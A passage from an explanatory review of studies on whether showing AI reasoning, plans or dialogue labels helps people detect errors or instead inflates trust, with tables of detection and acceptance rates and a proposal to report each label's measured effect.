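| | Plan first, then solution | Ordinary step-by-step reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred this format overall | 26% | 22% |
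| Located the planted error | 57.1% | 95.5% |
| Reported an error in sound reasoning | 19.2% | 7.7% |

Each person judged one example per format, so each format's results for errors are based on at most 50 judgements. The difference in locating errors is probably too large to be due to chance, but the difference in false alarms could be. The formats also differed in length and wording, which may have mattered more than the plan. Still, Zheng and colleagues expect a developer to find the wrong step, and the format that people liked best did not make this easier.

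Missing information is especially hard to notice. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), Park, Deng and colleagues showed 800 people a model's reasoning about moral situations. Readers reported an error in 69.0% of cases with a planted contradiction, 66.3% with an invented detail, 39.4% with a missing step, and 15.5% where the reasoning was sound. People who agreed with the model's verdict tended to trust it more and report fewer errors, and confident phrasing reduced detection further. Dialogue plans leave out most of the conversation by design, so a reader may not notice that a plan such as *question; concert* omits the cold.

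In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) studied people's trust in answers they could not easily check. Participants judged a model's answers, half of them wrong, to hard science and mathematics problems.

| What people saw with the answer | Accepted correct answers | Accepted wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% |
| The model's reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% |
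| A summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% |
| A later argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% |
| Later arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% |

The researchers conclude that reasoning makes people accept answers whether or not they are correct. Their figures are more favourable to reasoning than this conclusion, since acceptance of wrong answers hardly changed. Acceptance of wrong answers was lowest with arguments for and against, but each percentage is based on about 100 judgements, so the drop from 54.2% could be chance.

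Participants also rated whether each explanation helped them understand how the AI had reached its answer. They rated the model's own reasoning helpful 56.5% of the time and the later argument for the answer helpful 83.0% of the time, although a different model had written that argument.

The study closest to dialogue is *Watching AI Think* (Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues, 2026), in which people told a chatbot about a bad habit or a difficult feeling. For five seconds before its reply, some saw a statement of its intentions, such as offering "a safe and supportive environment" or expert guidance. The researchers used the same prompting for the replies in every condition, so the statements were not meant to guide them. Even so, people found the chatbot warmer and more empathic when it showed supportive intentions, and more competent and trustworthy when it showed expert ones. A label such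 as *sadness* could create a similar impression of sympathy even if the generator ignored it.

Labels would protect users better if they came with evidence of their effect. Lakkaraju, Slack and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Explainability as a Dialogue*, interviewed 26 doctors and policy researchers who used explanations of machine-learning models, and 24 disliked not knowing how accurate the explanations were. A dialogue system could provide this information by running the plan-replacement test in the background. It might report beside the label *question* that 18 of 20 trial replies contained a question under that plan, compared with 6 of 20 under *inform*.
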